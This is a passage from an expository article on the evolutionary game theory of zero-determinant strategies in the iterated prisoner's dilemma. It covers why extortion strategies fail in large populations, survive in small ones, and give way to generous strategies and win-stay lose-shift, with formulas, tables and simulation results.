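Under the replicator equation, the table produces endless cycles and whole families of rest points, and a small change to the model can lead to a very different outcome. Hilbe and colleagues therefore relied on simulations of finite populations with imitation and mutation. Extortioners were never the most common strategy in these simulations, though they do much better in very small populations, where a smaller share of a player's opponents use its own strategy.

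### An equalizer that wins its matches and dies out

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Their main example is not an extortioner but an equalizer. Suppose that an equalizer fixes every opponent's score at f, gets g from some rival strategy, and that the rival gets h from itself. The payoffs are then:

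| | vs equalizer | vs rival |
|---|---|---|
| Equalizer | f | g |
| Rival | f | h |

The first column is the same for both strategies because an equalizer imposes the score f on every opponent, including other equalizers. Only the second column can differ, so the equalizer spreads if g is greater than h and disappears if g is less than h. Since f doesn't affect this outcome, an equalizer's power over its opponents' payoffs gives it no advantage in evolution.

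Adami and Hintze used the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and the equalizer (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent's payoff to 2. The equalizer earns 27/11, about 2.45, against WSLS, so it wins each match. But two WSLS players earn 3 from each other, more than the equalizer earns against WSLS, so WSLS drives the equalizer to extinction from any starting mixture. The equalizer also loses to always defect, both in the population and in individual matches, where it earns 0.75 to its opponent's 2.

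Those calculations assume infinitely long matches and an infinitely large population. To check them, Adami and Hintze simulated 1,024 agents. In each time step, every agent played one move against each of eight randomly chosen others, and the program then replaced 0.1% of the population, favouring strategies with higher payoffs. A typical pair played about 500 moves before one of them was replaced. Averaged over 40 runs, populations that started with either 40% or 60% equalizers followed much the same course as in the replicator equation, and WSLS won.

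Other equalizers did no better against WSLS, except those that never break off mutual cooperation. These earn 3 against both themselves and WSLS, so neither side has an advantage. Adami and Hintze's contest shows that the equalizer loses to WSLS, but it doesn't establish which strategy would win if more were competing. With these payoffs, a defector earns an average of 3 from WSLS players, exactly what they earn from one another, and Hilbe and colleagues note that WSLS is then no longer evolutionarily stable.

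Some rivals do lose to the equalizer. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) let memory-one strategies evolve freely and found that conditions such as the mutation rate determined whether evolution ended in cooperation or defection. At low mutation rates, evolution led to a forgiving strategy, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42), which Adami and Hintze call the general cooperator. The equalizer earns 2.125 against the general cooperator, which earns 2.11 against itself, so without mutation the equalizer should narrowly win.

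The equalizer did not survive when mutation was added. Adami and Hintze started with a population of 1,024 equalizers and gave each of an offspring's five probabilities (one for the first move and four for the possible outcomes of a round) a 1% chance of changing at random. When they traced the final population's ancestry over about 500 generations, they found that the equalizer had evolved into the general cooperator. They argue that because a ZD strategy's probabilities must satisfy an exact equation, a random change to one of them almost always produces a strategy that is not ZD. About one newborn in twenty carried such a change, and the equalizer does poorly against many of the mutants, especially those that defect. A strategy that is stable against a given rival can therefore still be replaced by its own mutants if they keep appearing.

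Extortioners are weaker than equalizers because they decline even without mutation. An equalizer gives its own kind the same score as everyone else, but two extortioners give each other only P, while an opponent that cooperates gets more than P from either of them. With χ = 3 and the payoffs used here, an extortioner scores 1 against another extortioner, and a cooperator scores 1.91. Adami and Hintze conclude that an extortion strategy can never be evolutionarily stable, except in the limit of infinite χ, where cooperating with it no longer scores more than P. They also considered ZD strategies that recognise and cooperate with their own kind, which removes this disadvantage as long as no other strategy can fake the signal used for recognition.

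### Two meanings of "dominate"

An extortioner dominates its opponents only in Press and Dyson's sense of never losing a match. It does badly by the usual standard of game theory, which compares payoffs within a column of the five-strategy table. WSLS earns more than the extortioner against every opponent except always defect. Always defect earns at least as much as the extortioner against all five opponents, so it dominates the extortioner in this table.

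A computer tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012 shows the same gap. According to Shulman, their extortioner with χ = 2 came second in matches won but second to last in total points. *Overview of past Tournaments*, in the documentation of the Axelrod software library, counts 19 strategies but notes that the published account leaves the details of many of them unclear.

Dyson took the tournament as evidence that evolution favours extortion. In the online discussion, he wrote that the strategy with the best outcome was the worst for evolution, and that "cooperation loses and defection wins". His conclusion would follow if players compared themselves only with their last opponent and copied anyone who had beaten them. In the standard models, players compare average payoffs instead.

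Press and Dyson's result holds in a different situation, where a single "evolutionary" opponent adapts to a fixed extortioner. In simulations with χ = 5 and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they tried ten assumptions about which parts of the opponent's strategy were easiest to change. Every time, the opponent ended up earning 1.59 and the extortioner 3.94, more than the 3 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

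This is also why someone might choose extortion over always defecting, even though defection looks at least as good in every column of the table. The opponent's strategy is fixed within each column, but an opponent who learns will stop cooperating with a defector, leaving both with P, whereas they will learn to cooperate fully with an extortioner.

Press and Dyson cautioned that their player's adaptation was close to Darwinian evolution but not identical to it, since a real population with several genes affecting a trait does not simply climb towards higher payoffs. The larger difference is that players who adapt in a single population can also become extortioners, while the adapting player in Press and Dyson's model can only learn to cooperate more with one. In a population of cooperators, extortioners earn more, so imitators copy them.

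## Why extortioners survive in small populations

In a population of two, an extortioner never meets another extortioner, and its only opponent can never earn more than it does. With χ = 2 in the donation game, an extortioner earns 0.84 per round against a WSLS player, who earns 0.42. If the two imitate each other with s = 1 until they use the same strategy, both end up as extortioners about 60% of the time. Hilbe and colleagues note that this limiting case reproduces the two-player contest that Press and Dyson analysed.

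In a larger population, extortioners do meet each other and earn nothing when they do. How much this hurts them depends on N, because nobody plays against themselves. Suppose that one newcomer using strategy X joins N − 1 residents who all use strategy Y. The newcomer earns π_XY from every match. Each resident earns π_YX from its one match with the newcomer and π_YY from its N − 2 matches with other residents. The newcomer's average payoff exceeds a resident's by

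$$\frac{1}{N-1}\,(\pi_{XY} - \pi_{YX}) + \frac{N-2}{N-1}\,(\pi_{XY} - \pi_{YY})$$

The first bracket is the newcomer's lead over its opponent. The second is how much more the newcomer earns from a resident than residents earn from one another. The lead counts for everything in a population of two, half in a population of three, and about 1% in a population of 100. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) make this point in a preprint of *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, where they write that relative payoffs matter more than absolute payoffs in small populations. The lead matters only because a player's opponents might also copy it, or be copied by others instead.

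An extortioner never earns less than its opponent, but it often earns less from the other players than they earn from one another. When an extortioner with χ = 2 joins a population of WSLS players, it earns 0.42 more than each opponent does against it, but 1.16 less than WSLS players earn from one another. It therefore starts with an advantage only in a population of two. With χ = 100, it earns 1.12 more than each opponent and 0.87 less than WSLS players earn from one another, which gives it an advantage in populations of two or three.

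Other strategies also benefit from small populations. A player who always defects outscores a WSLS opponent by 2, far more than any extortioner does. In the simulations in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013), defecting strategies tended to dominate the smallest populations. Hilbe and colleagues add that the same effect can favour spite, behaviour that harms the actor but harms others more.

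### A population of five

In their supplement, Hilbe and colleagues work through an example with WSLS and a very greedy extortioner, with χ = 100. Two WSLS players earn 2 from each other, and two extortioners earn 0. When the two strategies meet, the extortioner earns 1.13 and the WSLS player 0.01. In an infinitely large population in which 40% use WSLS, the averages are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{WSLS:}\quad & 0.4 \times 2.00 + 0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.81 \\
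\text{Extortioner:}\quad & 0.4 \times 1.13 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.45
\end{aligned}
$$

Now take a population of five with the same proportions, two WSLS players and three extortioners. Each WSLS player has four opponents, one who uses WSLS and three who extort. Each extortioner also has four opponents, but two of them use WSLS. The averages become

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{WSLS:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2.00 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.01 = 0.51 \\
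\text{Extortioner:}\quad & \tfrac{2}{4} \times 1.13 + \tfrac{2}{4} \times 0 = 0.57
\end{aligned}
$$

Players do not play against themselves, so a WSLS player misses what would be its best match and an extortioner misses what would be its worst. One missing match makes little difference in a large population, but in a small one it can change which strategy earns more.

The order is different again at other mixtures:

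| WSLS players out of five | WSLS average | Extortioner average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

Whichever group is in the majority, extortioners or WSLS players, is ahead. With s = 1, a lone WSLS player among four extortioners takes over the population with a probability of about 17%, and a lone extortioner among four WSLS players does so with a probability of about 14%. Both figures are below the 20% for a neutral mutant, so each strategy resists replacement by the other. If these were the only two strategies and mutations were rare, the population would spend slightly more time with everyone playing WSLS than with everyone extorting, even though the extortioners in the example earn more.

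### How large a population has to be

For a given χ, there is a population size above which universal extortion no longer resists a WSLS player. Suppose that a lone WSLS player earns w from each of the N − 1 extortioners around it. Its average is then w. Each extortioner earns χw from the WSLS player and nothing from the other N − 2, so its average is χw/(N − 1). The WSLS player earns more if

$$w > \frac{\chi w}{N-1}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad N > 1 + \chi$$

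WSLS does worst against extortioners when only one player uses it, because each additional WSLS player gives the others a match worth 2. If a lone WSLS player outscores the extortioners, WSLS is ahead at every mixture, which is how Hilbe and colleagues state the condition. The condition holds in populations of at least four when χ = 2 and at least 102 when χ = 100, but the table for five players shows that WSLS can do well in much smaller populations once a few players use it.

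The comparison does not depend on b, c or the newcomer playing WSLS. Whatever strategy a lone newcomer plays, it gets a surplus of w from each match with an extortioner, while each extortioner gets χw from only one of its N − 1 matches. The same threshold therefore applies to any newcomer who sometimes cooperates with extortioners and gets a positive surplus from them.

Extortioners do better against unconditional cooperators when the population is small. In a very large population, extortioners with χ = 2 settle at 20% when cooperators make up the rest. In a finite population of N players with the same payoffs, the two strategies earn equal amounts when (N + 7)/5 of the players extort. That is 34% of a population of ten and 48% of a population of five. With three players, a lone cooperator and the two extortioners all average 1.14, so the cooperator loses the advantage it would have in a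 larger population.

### Simulations with every memory-one strategy

Hilbe and colleagues also ran simulations for N from 2 to 100 in which a mutant could have any four probabilities between 0 and 1. Mutations were so rare that at most two strategies were present at a time. Each run introduced 10 million mutants, with b = 3, c = 1 and very strong selection (s = 100).

Since a random mutant is almost never an exact extortioner, Hilbe and colleagues measured how much time the population spent within a distance of 0.1 of an extortion strategy, using each strategy's four probabilities as coordinates. They divided that time by the time expected by chance. By this measure, selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, and they put the change at about ten players. The formula N > 1 + χ cannot give a single cut-off here because mutants could have any extortion factor.

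Even where selection favours extortion, extortioners need not be common. Extortion strategies make up a very small share of all memory-one strategies, so a population can visit them several times as often as expected by chance and still spend most of its time elsewhere. By contrast, populations of more than 20 spent over 98% of their time at strategies within 0.5 of WSLS, although these make up only about 1.9% of the possible strategies.

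Extortioners might do well in small populations because players never meet themselves, or because chance matters more there. To separate the two effects, Hilbe and colleagues repeated the simulations but let players meet themselves with probability 1/N. This gives a population of five the same average payoffs as an infinite one with the same mix of strategies, but leaves imitation as random as before. Selection then no longer favoured extortion even in small populations, and extortioners became negligible once N exceeded five. WSLS-like play prevailed at every size, and average payoffs were already close to the maximum in small populations. This is good evidence that extortion succeeds in small populations because players never meet themselves, not because of chance.

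### A test with 164 strategies

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, tested the effect of population size under different conditions. They used 164 strategies from the Axelrod software library, including many with long memories and some trained by machine learning, and each match had a fixed number of rounds. For every pair of strategies, they estimated the chance that a single player using one would take over a population using the other, for population sizes (N) from 2 to 14. In each step, a player chosen with probability proportional to its payoff produced a copy, which replaced a random player. There was no mutation.

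Ranked by their average success as invaders, two extortioners and unconditional defection came out as follows:

| Strategy | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2nd | 43rd | 91st | 101st |
| Extortioner with χ = 4 | 16th | 81st | 120th | 145th |
| Extortioner with χ = 2 | 43rd | 107th | 139th | 152nd |

The extortioner with χ = 4 fell 65 places between N = 2 and N = 3, and another 64 by N = 14. Its rank for resisting invaders also fell, from 19th with two players to 68th with three and 117th with 14. These ranks depend on which strategies are in the library, but a large drop from two players to three would be expected if the weight on a player's lead falls from 1 to 1/2. Knight and colleagues conclude that a strategy's success in a population of two is a poor guide to its success in any larger one.

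### Payoffs, selection and mutation

Hilbe and colleagues also ran their simulations with benefits of 4 and 5 as well as 3, and with selection strengths of 1 and 10 as well as 100. In every case extortion became less common as N grew, and selection eventually disfavoured it. The decline was sharper under stronger selection. Replacing the whole population at once each generation, rather than one player at a time, gave the same pattern. Changing the payoffs to T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 made the most noticeable difference. Selection then favoured extortion in populations of up to about 20, roughly twice the limit in the donation game.

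The effect extends to other strategies that never let an opponent earn more than they do. Game theorists call these rivals, in contrast to partners, which cooperate fully with their own kind. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) summarises earlier work as showing that rivals do better than partners when the population is small and cooperation is costly, and worse in the opposite case. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) found that population size and the benefit of cooperation were the key factors in a well-mixed population, while longer memories made little difference.

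More frequent mutation does not remove the disadvantage of small populations, and can add to it. Nowak measured how long populations remained cooperative in donation games. In populations of 100, more mutation shortened the cooperative periods. In populations of 500 or 1,000, it left them about the same length or lengthened them, until mutation became so frequent that it overwhelmed selection. Nowak's explanation is that a large population can maintain a mixture of reciprocating strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Extortion has little to do with the shorter periods in populations of 100, because outscoring one opponent gives a player little advantage among that many. Low payoffs in a population of that size are therefore not in themselves a sign of extortion.

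### Small steps away from extortion

The simulations show how often extortion occurs but not how a population moves away from it. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) studied this using adaptive dynamics in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*. The method assumes that everyone in the population uses the same strategy, which changes in small steps in whichever direction gives mutants the best chance of taking over.

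The analysis covers all strategies that force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. A baseline payoff l and a slope 1/χ describe each relation. The baseline is what the strategy earns against itself, which is P for an extortioner and can be as high as R for a more cooperative strategy. The slope is the change in the opponent's payoff for each unit of change in the player's own.

In the donation game, extortioners have a baseline of l = 0, the payoff from mutual defection. Suppose a mutant appears in a population of extortioners with χ = 2. The mutant has the same χ but a baseline of 0.3, which makes it slightly more cooperative. When it meets a resident, each player enforces a linear relation between their payoffs, and both relations hold only if the mutant gets 0.1 and the resident gets 0.2. Residents get 0 against each other. In a very large population, each resident rarely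 meets the mutant, so residents average almost 0 and the mutant does better. In a small population, each resident meets the mutant more often, and the 0.2 it gets from those meetings can raise its average enough to remove the mutant's advantage.

To include this effect, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen replace the payoff A(p,q) of strategy p against strategy q with a corrected payoff:

$$\tilde{A}(p,q) = A(p,q) - \frac{A(p,q) + A(q,p)}{N}$$

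The term A(p,q)/N accounts for players not meeting themselves. The term A(q,p)/N reflects competition, since an opponent's payoff makes it a stronger rival. The corrected payoff is half the player's lead over its opponent when N = 2 and approaches the ordinary payoff as N grows.

Applying the method to corrected payoffs gives an equation for the baseline, which for strategies with a positive slope can be written in terms of χ:

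$$\frac{dl}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+\chi} - \frac{1}{N}$$

In the example, the mutant creates 0.3 of extra payoff in each match and keeps 0.1 of it, a share of 1/3. In general its share is 1/(1 + χ), and the baseline rises only if this share is larger than 1/N. Extortion can therefore be stable only if χ > N − 1. The threshold for a lone WSLS player is the same, but expressed as a condition on N. If χ is smaller, the population moves step by step towards full cooperation.

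In simulations with small mutations, populations of two stayed mostly near the minimum payoff, and extortion could persist there. Populations of ten clustered both near the minimum and near full cooperation. With 100 players, the average payoff was more than six times as high as with two. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen also varied the mutation rate (0.001 or 0.05) and the type of mutation (small or arbitrary). In all four combinations, payoffs were close to P in small populations and rose with population size. Arbitrary mutations led to more cooperation because they let populations jump out of states where small steps did not help.

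### What a steep demand is worth

The largest population in which extortion can last therefore depends on how much the extortioners demand. The table shows the population size at which a lone unconditional cooperator earns the same as the extortioners around it, with b = 3 and c = 1. In any larger population, the cooperator earns more.

| Extortion factor χ | Population size (1 + χ) | Each player's payoff at that size |
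|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.03 |

A population of 101 extortioners can resist a cooperator if they demand a hundredfold share, but the cooperator then brings each of them only 0.03 per round. They earn nothing before it arrives, while full cooperation would give everyone 2. Steep extortion lasts in a larger population because newcomers who cooperate cannot earn more than the extortioners, even though the extortioners collect little. Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, also found that steeper extortioners last longer, and that extortioners survive in a wider range of population sizes when games have more players.

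Even an extortioner with χ > N − 1 is protected only against small changes in strategy. Stewart and Plotkin proved that, when selection is weak, for any extortioner in a population of more than two, some generous strategy has a better chance of replacing it than a neutral mutant would. A generous strategy cooperates fully with cooperators and otherwise bears the larger share of the loss relative to R.

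Suppose a population has four extortioners with χ = 10 and one newcomer who always returns cooperation and forgives about one defection in ten. The newcomer earns 0.04 and the extortioners 0.11, so selection is against it at first. If a second player happens to adopt the generous strategy, the two earn 2 from each other and average 0.53 overall, while the extortioners average 0.22. With s = 1, the newcomer's chance of taking over is about 30%, compared with 20% for a neutral change. The extortioners therefore meet the first of Nowak and colleagues' two conditions for stability in a finite population, because a single newcomer earns less than they do, but fail the second, because the newcomer is more likely to take over than a neutral change would be.

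Selection does not preserve a high χ either. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen found that the slope stays constant under adaptive dynamics at every population size, because two strategies with the same baseline earn that baseline from each other whatever their slopes. Extortioners with χ = 50 and χ = 5 both get P when they meet, so χ can drift up or down by chance in a population of extortioners. If it drifts below N − 1, slightly more cooperative mutants do better than the extortioners around them.

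## How extortion opens the way to cooperation and generosity

Cooperators can easily invade a population of extortioners, because extortioners give a cooperating newcomer some payoff, while defectors give it none. In a large population of defectors and WSLS players, WSLS earns more than defectors only if its share exceeds c/(b − c), which is one half when b = 3 and c = 1. A lone WSLS player among 99 defectors would therefore have to spread by luck until about half the population used WSLS. With s = 1, its chance of taking over is about one in 16 million, according to the fixation formula.

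A lone defector among 99 WSLS players is also unlikely to take over, with about one chance in 2.2 million. Both chances shrink as the population grows, but their ratio stays the same. So if mutations are rare, a population of any size spends about 7.4 times as long with everyone defecting as with everyone playing WSLS. Hilbe and colleagues also found that defectors prevailed at every population size in simulations with only these two strategies.

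### A neutral way out of defection

A single extortioner in a population of defectors earns the same as they do, so it takes over a population of 100 by drift with probability 1/100. This is about 160,000 times the probability that a single WSLS player takes over.

Cooperative strategies can gain an advantage before extortioners take over completely. A rare WSLS player loses 0.5 per round against each defector and gains 0.42 from each extortioner, so it earns more than either once extortioners make up over 54% of the population. An unconditional cooperator loses 1 against a defector and gains 1.14 from an extortioner, so it does so above 47%. If extortioners do take over a population of 100, a single WSLS player has about a 35% chance of replacing them.

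This detour changes the long-run outcome. With only defectors and WSLS players, the population spends about 12% of its time in universal WSLS. When extortioners with χ = 2 are also possible mutants, the same formulas give more than 99.9% for N = 100. Hilbe and colleagues call extortioners catalysts because they help cooperation start but are rare once it has. The effect also appeared in their simulations with a mutation rate of 5%, where several strategies are usually present at once. In typical runs, a population of 100 stayed near universal defection without extortioners, but when they were included, they drifted in, WSLS replaced them, and the average payoff rose close to 2.

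Tit for tat is slightly better than extortion at leading a population out of defection. A tit-for-tat player earns nothing from defectors but 1 from other tit-for-tat players, so selection favours it as soon as there are two of them. It has about a 7% chance of replacing 100 defectors, and a WSLS player then has about a 7% chance of replacing tit for tat. Extortion is therefore one of several ways out of defection. The successful routes all go through an intermediate strategy that loses nothing to defectors and still rewards cooperation.

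### Simulations without extortioners

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen tested how much extortion matters by removing it. In their model of baselines and slopes, the strategy of always defecting has a baseline of 0. Its slope in the running example is −1/3, because a defector gains 3 whenever its opponent loses 1 by cooperating. When the slope is negative, anything that benefits the resident harms the mutant, so a slightly more cooperative mutant does worse.

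The slope can still drift, as it does among extortioners. Once it rises above zero, the residents become extortioners, and once the slope passes 1/(N − 1), the baseline starts to rise. If strategies change only in small steps, a population in this model must pass through or very near extortion to leave universal defection.

In the knock-out simulations, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen excluded every mutant within a distance of 0.1 of an extortion strategy. This lowered the average payoff at every population size above two, even though extortioners earn the lowest possible payoff against themselves. Without extortioners, populations of 100 almost never became cooperative.

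This is strong evidence that extortion helps when mutations are small, but weaker evidence about populations in which people or organisms can try very different strategies. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen note that when mutants can have any baseline and slope, some with a slope close to 1 and a baseline above P can invade defectors directly.

### Generous strategies

The populations that leave extortion behind often move towards its mirror image. A generous strategy enforces

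$$R - \pi_X = \chi(R - \pi_Y)$$

with χ greater than 1. If both players cooperate throughout, both get R. If they do not, the generous player X falls short of R by χ times as much as its opponent Y. X can therefore never finish ahead.

In the donation game with χ = 2, one such strategy always cooperates after the opponent cooperates and cooperates with probability 2/7 after the opponent defects. Each time the opponent defects, it saves 1 but loses an average of 5/7 × 3 in the next round, a net loss of 8/7. The generous player loses 3 and saves an average of 5/7 by retaliating, a net loss of 16/7. Against an extortioner with χ = 2, each act of cooperation by the opponent gains the opponent 8/7 and the extortioner 16/7. A constant defector averages 0.86 per round against this generous player, who averages −0.29. The defector scores more than the generous player but would have averaged 2 by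 always cooperating.

Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, drew attention to these strategies and entered one in the tournament where their extortioner did so badly. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the generous entry had the probabilities (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), which make its loss twice its opponent's. The documentation of the Axelrod library gives these ranks among the 19 strategies:

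| Strategy | Rank by points | Rank by matches won |
|---|---|---|
| Generous strategy with χ = 2 | 1st | 16th |
| Generous tit for tat | 2nd | 18th |
| WSLS | 7th | 13th |
| Extortioner with χ = 2 | 18th | 2nd |

A tournament's result depends on its entries, and this one had only 19. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, also found that generous programs earned more than extortionate ones in games against people.

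### Strategies that make cooperation the best reply

Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which memory-one strategies give an opponent no reason to do anything but cooperate. He called a strategy good if it always cooperates after mutual cooperation and if an opponent, whatever its memory, can get R (the payoff for mutual cooperation) or more only when both players get exactly R. If two players use good strategies and start by cooperating, each gets R and neither can gain by switching strategies.

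Akin proved that a strategy with p_CC = 1 is good exactly when

$$\frac{T-R}{R-S}\,p_{DC} < 1 - p_{CD} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{T-R}{R-P}\,p_{DD} < 1 - p_{CD}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the player retaliates after being exploited. The left-hand sides grow with the player's readiness to cooperate again after it has defected. The larger the temptation to defect, the less forgiving the player can therefore be. In the running example, the fractions are 1/3 and 1/2. Tit for tat and the generous strategy with probability 2/7 both satisfy the conditions. Generous tit for tat, which forgives two defections in three, narrowly fails because the two sides of the first condition are equal. It is an equalizer, so an opponent loses nothing by defecting.

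WSLS is good if 2R > T + P, which means b > 2c in the donation game. It is not good with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, because 2R then equals T + P.

Not every good strategy is generous. Grim, (1, 0, 0, 0), never cooperates again once either player has defected, and it is always good. Akin gives the example of an opponent that defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates otherwise. Grim ends up defecting forever and getting T, while the opponent gets S. A generous strategy can never outscore its opponent in this way. Among ZD strategies, the good ones are the generous strategies and their limiting case, tit for tat.

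### How generous a stable strategy can be

An opponent that considers only its own payoff will cooperate with a good strategy. In an evolving population, however, a mutant can also gain by lowering the residents' payoffs, so being good is not enough. Stewart and Plotkin asked which strategies are robust, meaning that no mutant has a better chance of replacing them than the neutral 1/N. They proved that under weak selection a generous ZD strategy is robust if its slope, 1/χ, is at least

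$$\frac{N+1}{2N-1}$$

The proof starts from a condition for weak selection. Let G be the generous resident and M any mutant, and write π_MG for what M earns against G. Selection does not favour the mutant's takeover if

$$(N-2)\,\pi_{MM} + (2N-1)\,\pi_{MG} \le (N+1)\,\pi_{GM} + 2(N-2)\,\pi_{GG}$$

This comes from expanding the fixation formula for small s. In a very large population, it amounts to comparing the two strategies' average payoffs when mutants make up one third of the population.

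Two generous players earn R from each other, so π_GG = R. Two mutants cannot average more than R each, because mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, so the most dangerous case is π_MM = R. Substitute both values and rearrange:

$$(2N-1)(R - \pi_{MG}) \ge (N+1)(R - \pi_{GM})$$

The brackets are the mutant's loss and the resident's loss, relative to R, when they play each other. A generous strategy ensures that the mutant's loss is always the slope times the resident's. If the slope is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1), the inequality holds for every mutant. If neither player loses anything, the two sides are equal, so a mutant that always cooperates with the residents can still replace them by drift.

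The limit leaves room for a fair amount of forgiveness. The last column of this table applies to generous strategies in the donation game that look only at the opponent's last move:

| Population size | Lowest robust slope | Highest robust χ | Most defections forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 1.97 | 28% |
| Very large | 0.50 | 2.00 | 29% |

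A resident that bears exactly twice its opponent's loss therefore falls short in every finite population, though only by a tiny amount when N is large. Generous tit for tat, with a slope of 0, falls far short.

The only fact the proof uses about play between mutants is that they cannot average more than R. It therefore covers mutants with any length of memory, including those that recognise their own kind and defect against everyone else. Dimou and McAvoy proved in 2025 that a longer memory would not let the generous player enforce new payoff relations either. The restriction to weak selection is more serious, because the inequality is only an approximation when payoffs strongly affect who imitates whom.

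Stewart and Plotkin proved that when N is above two, selection can replace any ZD strategy whose baseline is below R, including any extortioner, with a generous strategy. They also simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players with s = 1. The players started as extortioners and could mutate only to other ZD strategies. On average, the baseline rose from P towards R.

A second set of simulations allowed every memory-one strategy. Except when very small, populations spent more than 100 times as long within a distance of 0.05 of robust generous ZD strategies as expected by chance. They spent less time than expected near ZD strategies as a whole, so studies of the whole family had missed a successful part of it. The region around the robust generous strategies is a very small part of the whole strategy space, so the 100-fold figure does not mean that most players were generous.

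### Two thresholds for generosity

The threshold is much lower in Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen's analysis of small mutations, where a fully cooperative population resists less cooperative mutants if the slope of its strategy exceeds 1/(N − 1). In a population of 100, that is about 0.01, so a strategy could be stable even if its player lost 98 times as much as the opponent. Stewart and Plotkin's limit for a population of that size is less than twice the opponent's loss.

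The difference comes from what the mutants earn from one another. Suppose a mutant has the same slope σ as the residents but a baseline slightly below R, by an amount ε. When it meets a resident, the mutant loses σε/(1 + σ) and the resident loses ε/(1 + σ). When two mutants meet, each loses the whole of ε. This last loss holds the mutants back as they become more common. With these values, Stewart and Plotkin's inequality simplifies to

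$$\sigma \ge \frac{1}{N-1}$$

which is the boundary in the adaptive-dynamics analysis. The two results thus follow from the same condition applied to different mutants. A very generous population is safe from a mutant that is slightly less cooperative with everyone, but not from one that exploits the residents while cooperating fully with its own kind.

### Generosity or win-stay lose-shift

Hilbe and colleagues found that populations of more than 20 spent over 98% of their time near win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). Stewart and Plotkin concluded that generosity does best and identified a strategy that selection favours to replace WSLS. In some of their simulations, other strategies outcompeted WSLS even under strong selection and frequent mutation.

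Part of the disagreement comes from different measures of success. The 98% is the share of time spent within 0.5 of WSLS. The factor of 100 compares the time spent within 0.05 of a much smaller set with what chance would predict. The studies also differed in selection strength, with Hilbe and colleagues using s = 100 at every population size and Stewart and Plotkin using 100/N, which is 1 for a population of 100. Stewart and Plotkin also found that selection strongly favoured strategies near WSLS.

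The remaining difference depends on who else is in the population. When mistakes are very rare, a WSLS player and a generous player earn the full 2 from each other, so neither has an advantage in a population of just those two. They fare differently against everyone else. With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2 for both the generous strategy and the extortioner, their payoffs per round are as follows, with the opponent's payoff in brackets:

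| Opponent | Generous player earns | WSLS player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Own kind | 2 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Always defect | −0.29 (0.86) | −0.50 (1.50) |
| Extortioner | 0.67 (1.33) | 0.42 (0.84) |
| Always cooperate | 2 (2) | 2.50 (0.50) |

Generosity limits the damage from defectors. In a large population of defectors and generous players, the generous players earn more than the defectors once their share exceeds c/(b + 2c), or 20%, compared with 50% for WSLS. At s = 1, a lone generous player among 99 defectors takes over with a probability of about one in 500, which is below the neutral probability but more than 30,000 times that of a lone WSLS player. Generosity can also succeed in games where cooperation yields little. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, generous players need a share of 29% to earn more than defectors, whereas WSLS cannot hold out against defectors because b is less than 2c.

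The strength of WSLS is that it exploits unconditional cooperators. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that WSLS can in this sense distinguish them from other WSLS players, which tit for tat cannot do. The same article describes WSLS as vulnerable to unconditional defectors, while *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* says it resists them. Both can be right, because a WSLS player loses every match against a defector, but a large population of WSLS players keeps rare defectors out when b > 2c.

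WSLS therefore does best when the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost, selection is strong and mutations are rare. Stewart and Plotkin found that generous ZD strategies did particularly well when mutations were more frequent, even outperforming WSLS. This is probably because frequent mutation keeps introducing defectors, who lower a WSLS player's payoff more than a generous player's.

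In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) ran 204 strategies against one another in matches of 2,000 rounds, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Strategies trained by algorithms to maximise their scores took the top places. Several of these had longer memories, but a memory-one strategy came fourth. Stewart and Plotkin's generous entry came 31st, tit for tat came 69th, WSLS came 88th, and the extortioner with χ = 2 came 200th. These payoffs put WSLS at a disadvantage, since 2R equals T + P.

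### Why cooperation does not last

Like a population of defectors, a population of generous players is vulnerable because another strategy can drift in without earning less. Everyone cooperates, so an unconditional cooperator, who would never retaliate, earns 2 like everyone else. In a large population of unconditional cooperators and generous players of the kind in the table, a defector earns more than both once unconditional cooperators make up more than 8/15 of the population.

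That completes a cycle. With N = 100, s = 1 and χ = 2, the chances that a single newcomer takes over at each stage are:

| Residents | Newcomer | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Generous players | Always cooperate | 1% |
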